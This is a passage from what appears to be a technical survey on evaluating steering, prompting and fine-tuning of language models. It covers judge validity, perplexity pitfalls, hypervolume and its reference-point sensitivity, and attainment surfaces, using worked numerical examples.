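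These figures are good evidence that the judge's ratings correlate with human ratings, but the strength of the correlation is uncertain. If the five people all rated the same 30 outputs, a standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 0.28 to 0.78 for the judge's correlation. Even with 150 independent outputs, the range would be about 0.46 to 0.68. The difference between 0.58 and 0.57 is therefore far too small to be meaningful.

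The two figures may not even be comparable. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, a study of bias in chatbot answers, a judge also agreed with people better than they agreed with each other. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) suggests that this was probably because the judge's scores were compared with an average of three human ratings, which smooths out individual quirks. The size of this effect is easy to estimate. If any two people correlate at ρ, and their individual errors are independent, the correlation between one more person and the average of k people is

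r = ρ / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

If two people's ratings correlate at 0.57, one person's ratings should correlate at 0.70 with the average of five others. A judge that correlates at 0.58 is therefore about as good as another person if it was compared with individuals, but noticeably worse if it was compared with their average.

Thirty outputs are also too few to show whether the judge is biased toward a particular method, since an even split across six methods gives only five outputs each. This matters most for close results, such as FLAS's 0.022 lead over prompting on new concepts with the larger Gemma model. A slight bias toward one style of answer could produce a lead of that size. Yang and colleagues also apply the judge to answers in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the smaller model, the fluency loss from difference of means rises from 0.26 in English to 0.58 in those languages, and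 a check on English answers can't show how much of that increase is real.

Other checks are also small. *MetaSteer* (2026) compares GPT-4o-mini's ratings of 50 outputs with those of one postgraduate student and reports an intraclass correlation, another measure of agreement, of about 0.70. With only one human rater, there is no way to tell how much of the disagreement comes from GPT-4o-mini's errors.

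Two recent checks come closer to what a comparison of methods needs. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), 15 people rated the quality of analogies for 30 concepts, each in a prompted, a steered and a literal version, without knowing which was which. Average ratings were 3.80 for prompted answers, 3.16 for steered ones and 1.32 for literal ones, the same order as the judge's. The raters agreed moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.637 (like kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement, but it can handle many raters). These results directly support the judge's ranking of prompting above steering, though only for analogies.

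*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) checks a judge's ratings against people's at several steering strengths. Thirty people rated 200 requests written by a model playing a user, with six ratings per request. The judge's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.80 overall but at only 0.44 for informality, on which people also agreed less with each other. Between no steering and the highest strength, the average human rating rose from 2.23 to 3.77, while the judge's rose from 1.63 to 3.39. The judge gave lower ratings at both strengths but overstated the gain from steering by about 14%. A correlation alone would not show this, because it does not change when one rater is consistently harsher than another. Such a check can be inexpensive, as the 30 participants received £5.40 each, or £162 in total.

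### Why perplexity misleads

Perplexity needs no judge, which makes it a popular check on fluency. An experimenter gives the text to a language model and records the probability p that the model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of log p over all tokens)

If every token had a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity would be 10.

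Text stuck in a loop gets a low value, because after a few rounds a language model assigns a high probability to the next one. Macocco and colleagues give examples, scored by a separate 13-billion-parameter model:

| Text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", repeated several times | 4.29 |
| Two plain sentences about carrots as a plant and food | 5.15 |
| A storybook sentence about a young rabbit dreaming of the sun | 17.47 |
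| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 |

The worst text in the table scores as the most fluent by this measure. The last text is grammatical, but it is short and uses "carrot" in an unexpected place.

Across 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between average perplexity and the judge's fluency rating was 0. A rank correlation compares only the order of the scores. Very high perplexity can still indicate gibberish, but ornate writing also raises perplexity, as it did in some of the fine-tuned models.

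The type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words, matched judged fluency much better, with a rank correlation of 0.81. The repeated carrot text has three different words out of 18, a ratio of 0.17, and the rabbit sentence has 19 out of 21, a ratio of 0.90.

The ratio catches loops with little computation, but a high ratio does not prove that a text is good. The ratio ignores word order, so shuffling the rabbit sentence into nonsense would leave it at 0.90. It also tends to fall as texts get longer, so comparisons need texts of similar length. The fluency instructions list repetition as a reason for a rating of 0, so any measure of repetition will correlate with the ratings to some extent. Macocco and colleagues doubt that the ratio would still be sensitive enough for future methods whose damage is subtler than repetition.

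Raj, and Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, report steered models' perplexity on Wikipedia text. Because the models don't write that text, repetition in their output can't improve the score, but the score also doesn't directly measure how they write.

### Why exam questions can miss damage to writing

Exams such as MMLU can miss damage from steering because their answers are only one letter long. Suppose steering adds a 1% chance at every token that the model falls into a loop. The exam score would hardly change, because 99% of one-token answers would be unaffected, but only 37% of 100-token answers would finish without a loop.

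The exam's content is another problem because a model could still pick out correct facts after losing much of its ability to keep a consistent tone or organize an explanation. Multiple-choice tests can also mislead about whether a method achieved the target behavior, as Raj's free-text results showed.

Even a single written answer may be too short to reveal a loss of coherence. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) used steering to counteract system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation) that told a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to be dishonest or dismissive. One method added a vector of fixed strength to the model's internal state at every token. Two others changed that state only at tokens where it lay on the wrong side of a boundary. When the target was compassion, all three methods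 kept single answers coherent if applied at suitable layers. Over ten turns of conversation, however, coherence declined with the fixed vector and held up with the selective methods.

Herbster and colleagues also measured how many four-word sequences in each turn had appeared in an earlier one. Repetition grew even without steering, since people and models reuse more phrases as a conversation gets longer, so they reported unsteered conversations for comparison. The fixed vector added the most repetition. It also lowered MMLU scores, so MMLU did detect damage, but neither MMLU nor a single answer would have shown the gradual decline.

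### When broken text counts as success

Measurement errors are most misleading when damage on one axis raises the score on the other. AxBench is somewhat prone to this problem because its concept judge is instructed to ignore grammar. This keeps the concept and fluency ratings separate, but a broken answer can get credit for mentioning the concept. In one example from Wu and colleagues, a gibberish answer was rated 1 for the concept and 0 for fluency.

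AxBench's composite score handles that case well, since a zero for fluency makes the whole score zero. Plotting target success and side effects separately removes this protection. In SteerScope, such an answer would still count as half of the maximum target success, while its complete loss of fluency would add only one eleventh, or about 0.09, to the composite damage. It would probably lose relevance too, which would add at most another eleventh.

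Agreement between two automatic measures is weak evidence that either is right, because both can make the same error. Macocco and colleagues tested a substitute for the concept judge that takes less compute. It turns the concept and the text into vectors and measures how closely they point in the same direction. Its rank correlation with the judge was 0.97. Yet it gave the repeated carrot text 0.60, higher than the 0.54 for two sensible sentences about carrots, and the judge also gave high concept ratings to some texts that only repeated the concept.

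In the running example, suppose the experimenter adds a steering setting, S4, and collects 100 answers. Half are readable, with a quality of 1, and half are broken, with a quality of 0. The judge correctly measures the average quality as 0.50.

| | Readable answers | Broken answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Show the target behavior | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| Judge says they show it | 45 | 35 | 80 |

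S4's measured target success is 0.80 and its quality is 0.50, which puts it on the pooled Pareto front. Heavy fine-tuning (F2) has higher quality but a target success of only 0.75, and S3 has higher target success but a quality of 0.30. With a quality floor of 0.50, S4 would have the highest target success of the eligible points. Its true target success is 0.45, and at (0.45, 0.50) every other point except S3 dominates it. The mistake came from the error in measured target success, so an accurate quality score did not prevent it.

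One remedy is to count an answer as a success only if it is also readable, which gives S4 its correct target success of 0.45. Broken answers then lower a method's scores on both axes. That seems reasonable for a developer who has no use for a broken answer, whatever it mentions.

Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, filtered whole settings instead. They wanted to find good layers for steering without testing every one, and used GPT-4o-mini as a judge of both behavior and fluency. They noticed that strong steering often produced nonsense, which the judge could wrongly rate as the target behavior, such as hallucination. They therefore kept a combination of layer and strength only if more than 28 of its 32 answers scored at least 1 out of 2 for fluency.

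This limits the share of bad answers directly, but up to three broken answers can still pass. If the judge scored all three as fully showing the behavior, they would add at most 0.09 to an average score between 0 and 1, which is small next to most of the gains. With vectors averaged over whole responses, the best layers raised hallucination scores from 0.15–0.28 to 0.86–1.00 on the three models tested, so broken answers probably explain little of the effect.

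The exact cutoff doesn't seem to matter much either. Hundia and colleagues found that in most settings, either very few answers were broken or a large majority were, though they did not formally test other cutoffs. A greater weakness is that the filter and the behavior score rely on the same judge, GPT-4o-mini. If it missed some kind of broken text, both ratings could be wrong.

### Changing the question, the judge or the outcome

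Experimenters can test for some judging errors by having the judge compare answers instead of scoring them. Herbster and colleagues had their judge, GPT-oss-120B, rate answers from 0 to 100 and also choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. For each method and trait, they ran a tournament between five steering strengths and two unsteered versions, and converted the wins and losses into Elo ratings, as used in chess. The order of the strengths matched the order from the direct scores.

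This makes it less likely that the result comes from how the judge uses a 100-point scale. But the same model made both kinds of judgment, so a preference for longer answers, for example, could affect both. The tournaments also compared only strengths of the same method, so they don't test how different methods rank.

Rescoring the same answers with a judge from another developer would be a stronger test. Hundia and colleagues used a single judge and left that comparison for later work. The closest comparison is between AxBench and the study by Macocco and colleagues, which used different judges with similar instructions. Both found prompting better than difference of means at adding concepts. The two studies also used different models and concepts, so their agreement is better evidence for that broad finding than for the validity of either judge.

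Some outcomes can be measured without ratings. In a version of the game Among Us, Herbster and colleagues steered the deceptive players toward honesty. The other players' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with one selective method and to 80% with the other. A deceptive player who could no longer write sensibly would probably also lose, so researchers still need to check the text separately.

Hundia and colleagues also tested whether the model's internal state could replace the judge. They ran each finished answer through the model again without steering, and checked whether its state was closer to the training examples with the behavior or to those without it. On multiple-choice questions, this method was almost always right for three of the five behaviors and close to guessing for the other two. On free text, the results varied widely between behaviors, models and ways of building the vector.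 However, the judge provided the labels used as the correct answers for free text, so some of the apparent failures could be the judge's mistakes.

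## Hypervolume: measuring the area a method covers

Hypervolume combines the operating points measured for each method into one number. With two objectives, it is the area of the chart that the points dominate, and with three or more it is a volume. It is measured from a lower corner called the reference point, and scores below that point add nothing to the total.

Eckart Zitzler and Lothar Thiele introduced hypervolume in the late 1990s to compare evolutionary algorithms, which search for good solutions by repeatedly varying and selecting candidates. It is now common in multi-objective alignment, where researchers train language models to balance goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A method gets a higher hypervolume if it offers a range of good settings, which a composite score at one setting can't capture. But the choice of reference point can change which method scores highest.

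### Computing the area

Each operating point covers the rectangle between itself and the reference point, which contains every pair of scores that the point matches or beats. The hypervolume of a set A, measured from the reference point r, is the area its rectangles cover together, with overlaps counted once:

HV(A, r) = area of the union of the rectangles from r to a, for every point a in A

Shang, Shu and Ishibuchi (2022), in *Learning to Approximate*, give the general definition for any number of objectives.

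To calculate the area for two objectives, first discard any point that another point dominates, and any point that fails to beat the reference point on both axes. Then sort the rest by target success. If the remaining points are (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ) and the reference point is (x₀, y₀), then

HV = (x₁ − x₀)(y₁ − y₀) + (x₂ − x₁)(y₂ − y₀) + … + (xₙ − xₙ₋₁)(yₙ − y₀)

Each term is the area of one vertical slice. For steering in the running example, measured from (0, 0), the slices are:

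| Target success | Width | Height | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Total | | | 0.65 |

Fine-tuning covers 0.65 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.6125, and prompting covers 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57. Steering therefore ranks first and prompting last.

A method's area is the share of developers it can satisfy if each developer requires a minimum target success and a minimum quality, and every pair of minimums between 0 and 1 is equally common. Steering has a suitable setting for 65% of these developers, fine-tuning for 61% and prompting for 57%. The area is also the method's best target success averaged over all quality floors from 0 to 1, counting a floor the method cannot meet as 0. Steering's best target success is 0.90 at floors up to 0.30, 0.70 at floors from there to 0.70, 0.50 at floors from there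 to 0.90, and 0 above that, which averages 0.65.

Real quality requirements are not spread evenly. Hardly anyone would accept a quality of 0.10, but minimum quality requirements between 0 and 0.30 account for 0.27 of steering's hypervolume of 0.65.

A developer who can use all three methods may care more about how much area each one adds to the other two. Shang and colleagues define the hypervolume contribution of a point as the change in area from adding or removing it, and the same calculation works for a whole method. All six points together cover 0.7225. Removing steering reduces this by 0.05, removing prompting by 0.035, and removing fine-tuning by 0.0225. Fine-tuning covers more area than prompting on its own but adds less to the combined area, because its two points lie close to points from the other methods.

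### How the reference point changes the winner

If outputs are useless when target success is below 0.4 or quality is below 0.6, an experimenter could use (0.4, 0.6) as the reference point. Prompting then covers 0.20 × 0.35 = 0.07, fine-tuning covers 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, and steering covers 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.05. Steering's strongest setting, S3, adds no area, and the ranking is the reverse of the one with (0, 0) as the reference point.

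The table compares these two reference points with two others that an experimenter could take from the data.

| Reference point | How chosen | Prompting | Steering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Lowest possible scores | 0.570 | **0.650** | 0.613 |
| (0.50, 0.30) | Worst scores observed | 0.065 | 0.080 | **0.113** |
| (0.46, 0.235) | Worst observed, minus 10% of the range | 0.100 | 0.133 | **0.153** |
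| (0.40, 0.60) | Lowest useful scores | **0.070** | 0.050 | 0.063 |

Each method wins at least once, and a small change in the reference point can change the winner. If the reference point has a target success of 0, steering wins when the reference quality is below 0.25, fine-tuning wins between 0.25 and about 0.283, and prompting wins above that. Few experimenters could justify choosing a reference quality of 0.2 over 0.3, but that choice determines whether steering or prompting wins.

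This problem is well known in research on evolutionary algorithms. Ishibuchi, Imada and colleagues (2017) noted that researchers had not discussed in detail how to choose a reference point for a fair comparison. They suggested this may be because a point slightly worse than the nadir seemed to work well. The nadir combines the worst score on each objective along the Pareto front. Ishibuchi (2022) reports that different reference points produce different comparison results, and recommends using more than one performance measure.

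In multi-objective alignment, the scores often come from reward models, networks that rate how well an answer meets a goal. Many reward models have no lowest possible score, so experimenters usually take the reference point from the results. *Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the worst score on each objective across all its experiments. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) takes the worst scores among the methods it compares, then subtracts a tenth of the range on each objective. The subtraction gives some area to points that have the worst score on an objective. In the running example, S1 has the lowest target success and S3 has the lowest quality, so neither covers any area when the reference point combines the worst observed scores.

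Both rules make the ranking of two methods depend on which other methods are in the experiment. Suppose someone adds a fourth method to the running example, with a single setting at (0.10, 0.05), which is too poor for anyone to use. If the reference point combines the worst observed scores, it moves from (0.50, 0.30) to (0.10, 0.05). Steering now covers 0.52, fine-tuning 0.495 and prompting 0.45, so steering replaces fine-tuning as the winner even though the scores of the original three methods haven't changed.

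Another option is to measure improvement over the unmodified model. *APEX* (2026) trains an image generator on four objectives: accuracy of text in the images, human preference, technical image quality and aesthetics. For its main results, it uses the original model's scores as the reference point. The paper reports one final setting for each method, so each method's hypervolume is the product of its four improvements. The proposed method scored 4.49 × 10⁻⁵ and a baseline with equal fixed weights scored 0.41 × 10⁻⁵, a ratio of 10.9.

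For other analyses, *APEX* uses a lower reference point, based on scores from early in training. With that reference point, the same final scores give hypervolumes of about 8.9 × 10⁻⁴ for the proposed method and 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ for the baseline, a ratio of 2.3. (The paper reports a ratio of 3.2 here, but it uses ten checkpoints from each training run.) The proposed method has the larger hypervolume with either reference point, but the elevenfold difference is mostly due to the baseline's aesthetic score being so close to the original model's.

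A model trained only to render text had a hypervolume of exactly zero in the main results. Its text accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.92, but its technical quality fell from 4.07 to 4.06 and its aesthetic score from 5.39 to 5.32. Scoring methods this way would be a serious problem in a comparison of prompting, steering and fine-tuning. The unmodified model usually has the best quality, so a method that greatly improved target success with a tiny loss of quality would score zero.

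Adding objectives also magnifies small differences. If one method scores 0.9 on each of twelve objectives and another scores 0.8, their hypervolumes measured from zero are 0.28 and 0.07. Exact calculations also become slow with many objectives. Shang and colleagues describe a common approximation, which is to draw random points and count how many fall inside the region being measured.

The most defensible reference point is the lowest score that an intended user could accept on each objective, chosen before the experiment. If users have different minimums, the experimenter can report the ranking of methods for several reference points and show where it changes.

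### What a larger area says about dominance

In *Performance Assessment of Multiobjective Optimizers*, Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues (2003) call set A better than set B if, for every point in B, A has a point that matches or dominates it, and the reverse is not true. This is slightly weaker than the dominance between methods defined earlier, because the two sets may share some points.

If A is better than B, it has the larger hypervolume, provided that every point beats the reference point on every objective. A covers everything that B covers, and at least one of its points covers something more. The condition matters because improvements outside the measured region don't change the hypervolume. With the reference point at (0.4, 0.6), steering has a hypervolume of 0.05 with or without S3, and this would stay the same if a better vector moved S3 from (0.90, 0.30) to (0.95, 0.55).

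A set that covers more area is not necessarily better. Steering covers more area than prompting when measured from (0, 0), but none of its points dominates P, and P dominates S1. The larger area proves only that prompting, as a set, is not better than steering.

More scores of the same kind cannot solve this problem in general. Zitzler and colleagues showed that no score computed from one set at a time, and no finite combination of such scores, can indicate whether one set is better than another. A single score where higher is better fails because two numbers are always either equal or in order, while two sets of points can be incomparable, which is different from being equally good.

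Even if several scores all favor one method, it may not be better as a set. With (0, 0) as the reference point, steering has a larger hypervolume than fine-tuning, as well as higher maximum target success (0.90 against 0.75), higher maximum quality (0.90 against 0.85) and more settings to choose from. But steering is not better as a set, because none of its settings matches fine-tuning's F1 at (0.65, 0.85). Another score might detect this case, but fronts can have any shape, and a fixed number of scores cannot distinguish every shape that matters.

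Scores computed from two sets together can avoid the limit if they are designed properly. One example is coverage, the share of set B's points that set A's points match or dominate. A is better if it covers all of B and B does not cover all of A. Prompting covers one of steering's three points, and steering does not cover prompting's only point. With only a few settings per method, experimenters can also compare the points directly, and they should do so whenever they report a hypervolume.

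### When rescaling changes the order

Changing the units of an axis does not affect the ranking if the reference point changes with them. Expressing quality as a percentage instead of a fraction, for example, multiplies every area by 100. Similarly, the rescaling in *APEX*, which divides three of its four scores by 26, 5 and 10, does not affect the ratio of 10.9. A plain average lacks this advantage, because switching quality to a percentage would give it far more weight than target success.

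Rescaling an axis nonlinearly can reverse which method has the larger hypervolume. Suppose one method has a single point at (0.6, 0.6) and another has one at (0.9, 0.35). With (0, 0) as the reference point, the first method covers an area of 0.36 and the second covers 0.315. If we square the scores on the first axis, the points become (0.36, 0.6) and (0.81, 0.35), and the second method now covers the larger area, 0.2835 against 0.216. The order reverses because squaring changes the distances between scores, and hypervolume depends on those distances. Squaring keeps the scores on the axis in the same order, so it doesn't change which points dominate which.

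Experimenters often make this kind of choice without intending to affect the ranking. For example, they might plot either perplexity or its logarithm. A rise in perplexity from 20 to 40 is twice as large as a rise from 10 to 20, but the two are equal on the logarithmic scale. Lee and colleagues measure humor with the raw output of a classifier, which has no fixed limits. Converting the average outputs to values between 0 and 1 would also preserve dominance but could change the hypervolume ranking. The best scale is one on which equal steps matter about equally to users, but few measures used for language models were designed to have that property.

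### More settings mean more area

Adding a setting can never reduce a method's hypervolume, so the measure favors methods tested at many settings. In the running example, if each method uses only its best setting, the areas measured from (0, 0) are 0.57 for prompting, 0.5525 for fine-tuning and 0.49 for steering. With two settings, steering reaches 0.59, still less than fine-tuning's 0.6125. Steering leads in the full comparison only because it has a third setting.

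Many published experiments are far less balanced. A hypervolume computed from SteerScope would compare 14 strengths of most steering methods with one setting of each prompt and each fine-tuned model. A method with more points also has more chances to include a lucky score. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by testing every method at the same 11 combinations of preference weights. Ishibuchi (2024) lists the number of solutions as one of the choices that affect whether a comparison of evolutionary algorithms is fair.

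If one method has been tested at more settings than another, the experimenter can keep only a fixed number of them. A common approach is to add settings one at a time, always choosing the one that increases hypervolume the most. *Reference Point Specification in Greedy Inclusion Hypervolume-based Subset Selection* points out that hypervolume can favor unevenly spaced points, depending on the reference point. In the running example, choosing two steering settings with the reference point at (0, 0) keeps S2 and S1, while moving it to (0.4, 0) keeps S2 and S3. The experimenter should also score the chosen settings again on new data, for the same reason that a selected steering strength should be scored again.

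### Steps, straight lines and mixtures

The calculation above treats a front as a staircase, which counts only the area covered by settings the experimenter tested. Joining the points with straight lines adds a triangle above each step. With (0, 0) as the reference point, this raises the hypervolume of steering from 0.65 to 0.71 and that of fine-tuning from 0.6125 to 0.625, while prompting stays at 0.57 because it has only one point.

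From (0.4, 0.6), the choice changes the winner:

| Shape of the front | Prompting | Steering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | **0.0700** | 0.0500 | 0.0625 |
| Straight lines | 0.0700 | 0.0725 | **0.0750** |

For steering, a straight line between two tested strengths is a guess about the strengths in between. Testing more strengths is better, because it makes the steps smaller and the choice between lines and steps less important.

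There is another way to reach the line that involves no guessing. A developer can use one setting for some requests and a different setting for the rest, chosen at random. The average scores then lie exactly on the line between the two points, in proportion to how often each setting is used. Alternating equally between P and S3, for example, gives

((0.60 + 0.90) / 2, (0.95 + 0.30) / 2) = (0.75, 0.625)

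This mixture has the same target success as F2 and higher quality (0.625 against 0.60), so it dominates F2 on average. Using P for two thirds of requests and S3 for the rest gives about (0.70, 0.73), which dominates S2. P, F1 and S3 are the only points that no mixture dominates. They are also the only points that can have the highest weighted average, because both calculations pick out points on the outer edge of the chart.

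But half the outputs in the equal mixture come from S3, whose average quality is 0.30. A user of F2 would always get answers from a setting that averages 0.60, while a user of the mixture couldn't predict whether the next answer would be excellent or poor. Mixtures suit applications where only the total matters, such as generating a large dataset and filtering out the bad examples. For a chatbot, the staircase is usually the more accurate measure.

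Mixing is also a baseline for methods that combine models. Rewarded Soups, for example, trains one model for each goal and averages the models' weights to get intermediate behavior. Randomly choosing one of those models for each request would produce average scores on the straight line between them. Averaging the weights is worthwhile if it does better than that line, needs less computation or gives more consistent answers.

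### Hypervolume in multi-objective alignment

These experiments usually vary a set of preference weights, such as 80% harmless and 20% helpful. Lee and colleagues introduce MAESTRO, which combines prompting with fine-tuning. It writes the weights into the prompt and uses reinforcement learning (training on scored outputs) to teach a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to follow them. Training concentrates on the weights that the model currently handles worst.

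The table compares it with four other methods on two tasks. The first task is to balance harmlessness and helpfulness when answering questions from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. The second is to balance brevity and clarity with faithfulness when writing summaries. Bone Soups is a variant of Rewarded Soups. Rewards-in-Context fine-tunes a model to follow target scores in the prompt, and Panacea puts the preference weights into a LoRA adapter. The scores are averages over five runs.

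| Method | Questions, hypervolume | Questions, inner product | Summaries, hypervolume | Summaries, inner product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 8.790 | 0.976 | 0.923 | 0.329 |
| Bone Soups | 9.475 | 1.124 | 1.470 | 0.645 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.603 | 0.828 | 1.321 | 0.331 |
| Panacea | 7.717 | 0.766 | 0.790 | **0.670** |
| MAESTRO | **10.590** | **1.320** | **1.478** | 0.604 |

The inner product measures whether the model follows the requested weights, which hypervolume does not. It multiplies each score by its requested weight, adds the results, and averages over all the requests. Suppose a model's (helpfulness, harmlessness) scores are (2, 0) when it is asked to be entirely helpful and (0, 2) when it is asked to be entirely harmless. Its average inner product is 2. If the two pairs of scores were swapped, so that the model refused when asked to be helpful, its average inner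 product would be 0, but its hypervolume would not change.

On the summaries, Panacea ranks last on hypervolume and first on inner product. Its average doesn't show how widely its scores vary across preferences. It has the lowest score for its worst-served preference and the largest gap between its best-served and worst-served ones. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite disagreement between the two measures. It trains a reward model to guide an unmodified language model's choice of each token, and compares this method with three others. GenARM, an earlier method of the same kind, came second on hypervolume (99.34) but last on inner product (0.80). PARM led on both (113.38 and 2.59).

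The same distinction matters for steering, because a vector that covers a large area is of limited use if a developer can't predict which strength will produce which behavior. A large hypervolume shows that a good setting exists among those tested, but it doesn't measure how hard it would be to find one for a new concept.

Percentage differences in hypervolume also need care because they depend on the reference point. In the running example, steering's hypervolume is 14% higher than prompting's when measured from (0, 0) but 29% lower when measured from (0.4, 0.6). PARM's hypervolume is 14.1% higher than GenARM's, but the paper does not give the coordinates of its reference point, so readers cannot tell how sensitive that figure is to the choice. Tan and colleagues report a hypervolume 31.7% higher than Rewards-in-Context's on BeaverTails, using their worst observed scores as the reference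 point. Hypervolumes from different papers are comparable only if the scores, scales and reference point are the same. Tan and colleagues list the lack of a standard evaluation method as a limitation of the field.

None of these papers includes activation steering, so they do not show how it would rank. Lee and colleagues compare their trained model with prompting alone. They trained the model on one pair of goals and tested it on another, then gave the same prompts to the base model. The trained model's scores covered a range four to five times as wide as the base model's. This is good evidence that fine-tuning can make prompts much more effective at controlling behavior, at least for an older 7-billion-parameter model and prompts that state percentages. A newer model, or prompts that describe the wanted behavior in words, might narrow the gap.

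Lee and colleagues also report the standard deviation of hypervolume across runs, which matters most when two methods are close. On questions, MAESTRO leads Bone Soups by 1.115, with standard deviations of 0.221 for MAESTRO and 0.107 for Bone Soups. On summaries, MAESTRO leads by only 0.008 and its standard deviation is 0.111, so another five runs could easily put Bone Soups ahead.

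## Attainment surfaces: showing what a method reaches reliably

Repeating an experiment usually gives a somewhat different front, because a steering vector built from other training examples, or an adapter trained with another random seed, gets different scores at the same settings. The mean and standard deviation of hypervolume show how much the runs differ overall, but a developer also needs to know which combinations of target success and quality a new run is likely to reach. Attainment surfaces show this on the chart.

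### Why averaging or overlaying runs misleads

Averaging scores across runs can give a result that no run achieves. Take two invented methods with one operating point per run. Method A always scores (0.6, 0.6). Method B scores (0.9, 0.4) in half of its runs and (0.4, 0.9) in the other half. B's average is (0.65, 0.65), which dominates A, but no run of B reaches 0.6 on both objectives. *Inferential performance assessment of stochastic optimisers and the attainment function* (Grunert da Fonseca, Fonseca and Hall, 2001) warns that when a front curves inward, the average of several results can lie beyond anything the method can produce.

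Overlaying the runs causes a different problem. The table gives invented scores for four runs of a steering method, each tested at two strengths.

| Run | Lower strength | Higher strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.50, 0.90) | (0.70, 0.70) |
| 2 | (0.55, 0.85) | (0.65, 0.75) |
| 3 | (0.50, 0.80) | (0.60, 0.60) |
| 4 | (0.60, 0.90) | (0.80, 0.50) |

The Pareto front of all eight points consists of (0.60, 0.90), (0.65, 0.75), (0.70, 0.70) and (0.80, 0.50). These come from three different runs, and no single run reaches all of them. Measured from (0, 0), the pooled front has a hypervolume of 0.66, while the four runs average 0.56 and the best has 0.64. Further runs can only push the pooled front outward, so a method looks better the more often someone repeats the experiment.

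Plotting the points without joining them avoids this exaggeration, but it hides most of the information about how each run's points were spread along the front, as Fonseca and Fleming (1996) point out in *On the Performance Assessment and Comparison of Stochastic Multiobjective Optimizers*. Drawing a separate staircase for every run preserves that information, but the chart soon becomes too crowded to read. According to *Graphical Tools for the Analysis of Bi-objective Optimization Algorithms* (López-Ibáñez, Stützle and Paquete, 2010), researchers often show one "representative" run instead, which they tend to choose arbitrarily.

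### The attainment function and its surfaces

Fonseca and Fleming proposed counting how often a method's runs reach each possible goal. A goal is a pair of minimum scores, such as a target success of 0.6 and a quality of 0.7. A run reaches the goal if at least one of its operating points meets both minimums, so a run with points at (0.9, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.9) does not reach (0.6, 0.7).

Grunert da Fonseca and colleagues gave this idea its formal definition. The attainment function of a method is

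α(z) = the probability that one run reaches the goal z

Experimenters can't observe this probability directly, so they estimate it from n runs with the empirical attainment function:

αₙ(z) = (number of runs that reach z) / n

In the example, all four runs reach (0.5, 0.8), so the estimate there is 1. Runs 1, 2 and 4 reach (0.6, 0.7), which gives 0.75. Only run 1 reaches (0.7, 0.7), which gives 0.25.

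The definition applies to a run with any number of operating points, so it can cover both a single prompt and a sweep of 14 steering strengths. The sweep still has the advantage of more settings.

An attainment surface is the boundary of the goals that at least a given share of runs reach. The 50% surface is like a median, and the 25% and 75% surfaces are like quartiles. The 25% surface lies farthest out because only a quarter of runs need to reach the goals on it, while the 75% surface marks more modest goals that runs reach more reliably.

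To draw the surfaces, we list, for each level of target success, the best quality each run offers at or above that level, sorted from best to worst. With four runs, the best value belongs to the 25% surface, the second to the 50% surface and the third to the 75% surface. The list needs a new row only at levels where some run's best quality changes.

| Target success needed | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | 25% surface | 50% surface | 75% surface |
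|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Above 0.50, up to 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Above 0.55, up to 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Above 0.60, up to 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.75 | none | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Above 0.65, up to 0.70 | 0.70 | none | none | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | none |
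| Above 0.70, up to 0.80 | none | none | none | 0.50 | 0.50 | none | none |

Each of the last three columns forms an attainment surface when plotted against target success with horizontal and vertical steps. Plots commonly show the 50% surface as a line and shade the band between the other two.

A developer can use the width of the band to judge whether one run is enough. At a target success of 0.50, the band covers only qualities from 0.85 to 0.90, so one run is probably enough. At 0.60, it covers 0.70 to 0.90, and a developer who needs that success rate may want to build several vectors and keep the best.

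Some charts also show the best surface, which marks the goals reached in at least one run, and the worst surface, which marks the goals reached in every run. Fonseca and Fleming caution that the worst surface depends strongly on the number of runs. One bad run is enough to move it, while the quartiles are steadier.

### Plotting the difference between two methods

Two sets of surfaces on one chart can be hard to compare, so López-Ibáñez and colleagues plot the difference between the two methods' attainment functions. They combine the runs of both methods to find all the places where the share of runs reaching a goal changes. At each place, they calculate the share of each method's runs that reach the goal and subtract one from the other. One panel shows where the first method is ahead and another shows where the second is ahead, with darker shading for larger differences.

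For methods A and B, the chart has four kinds of region:

| Goal | Runs of A that reach it | Runs of B that reach it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores up to 0.4 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| One score up to 0.4, the other from 0.4 to 0.6 | 100% | 50% | A ahead by 50 points |
| Both scores from 0.4 to 0.6 | 100% | 0% | A ahead by 100 points |
| One score up to 0.4, the other from 0.6 to 0.9 | 0% | 50% | B ahead by 50 points |

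A is better for balanced requirements. Only B works for a developer who needs 0.8 on one objective and can accept 0.3 on the other, although about half of B's runs will favor the wrong objective.

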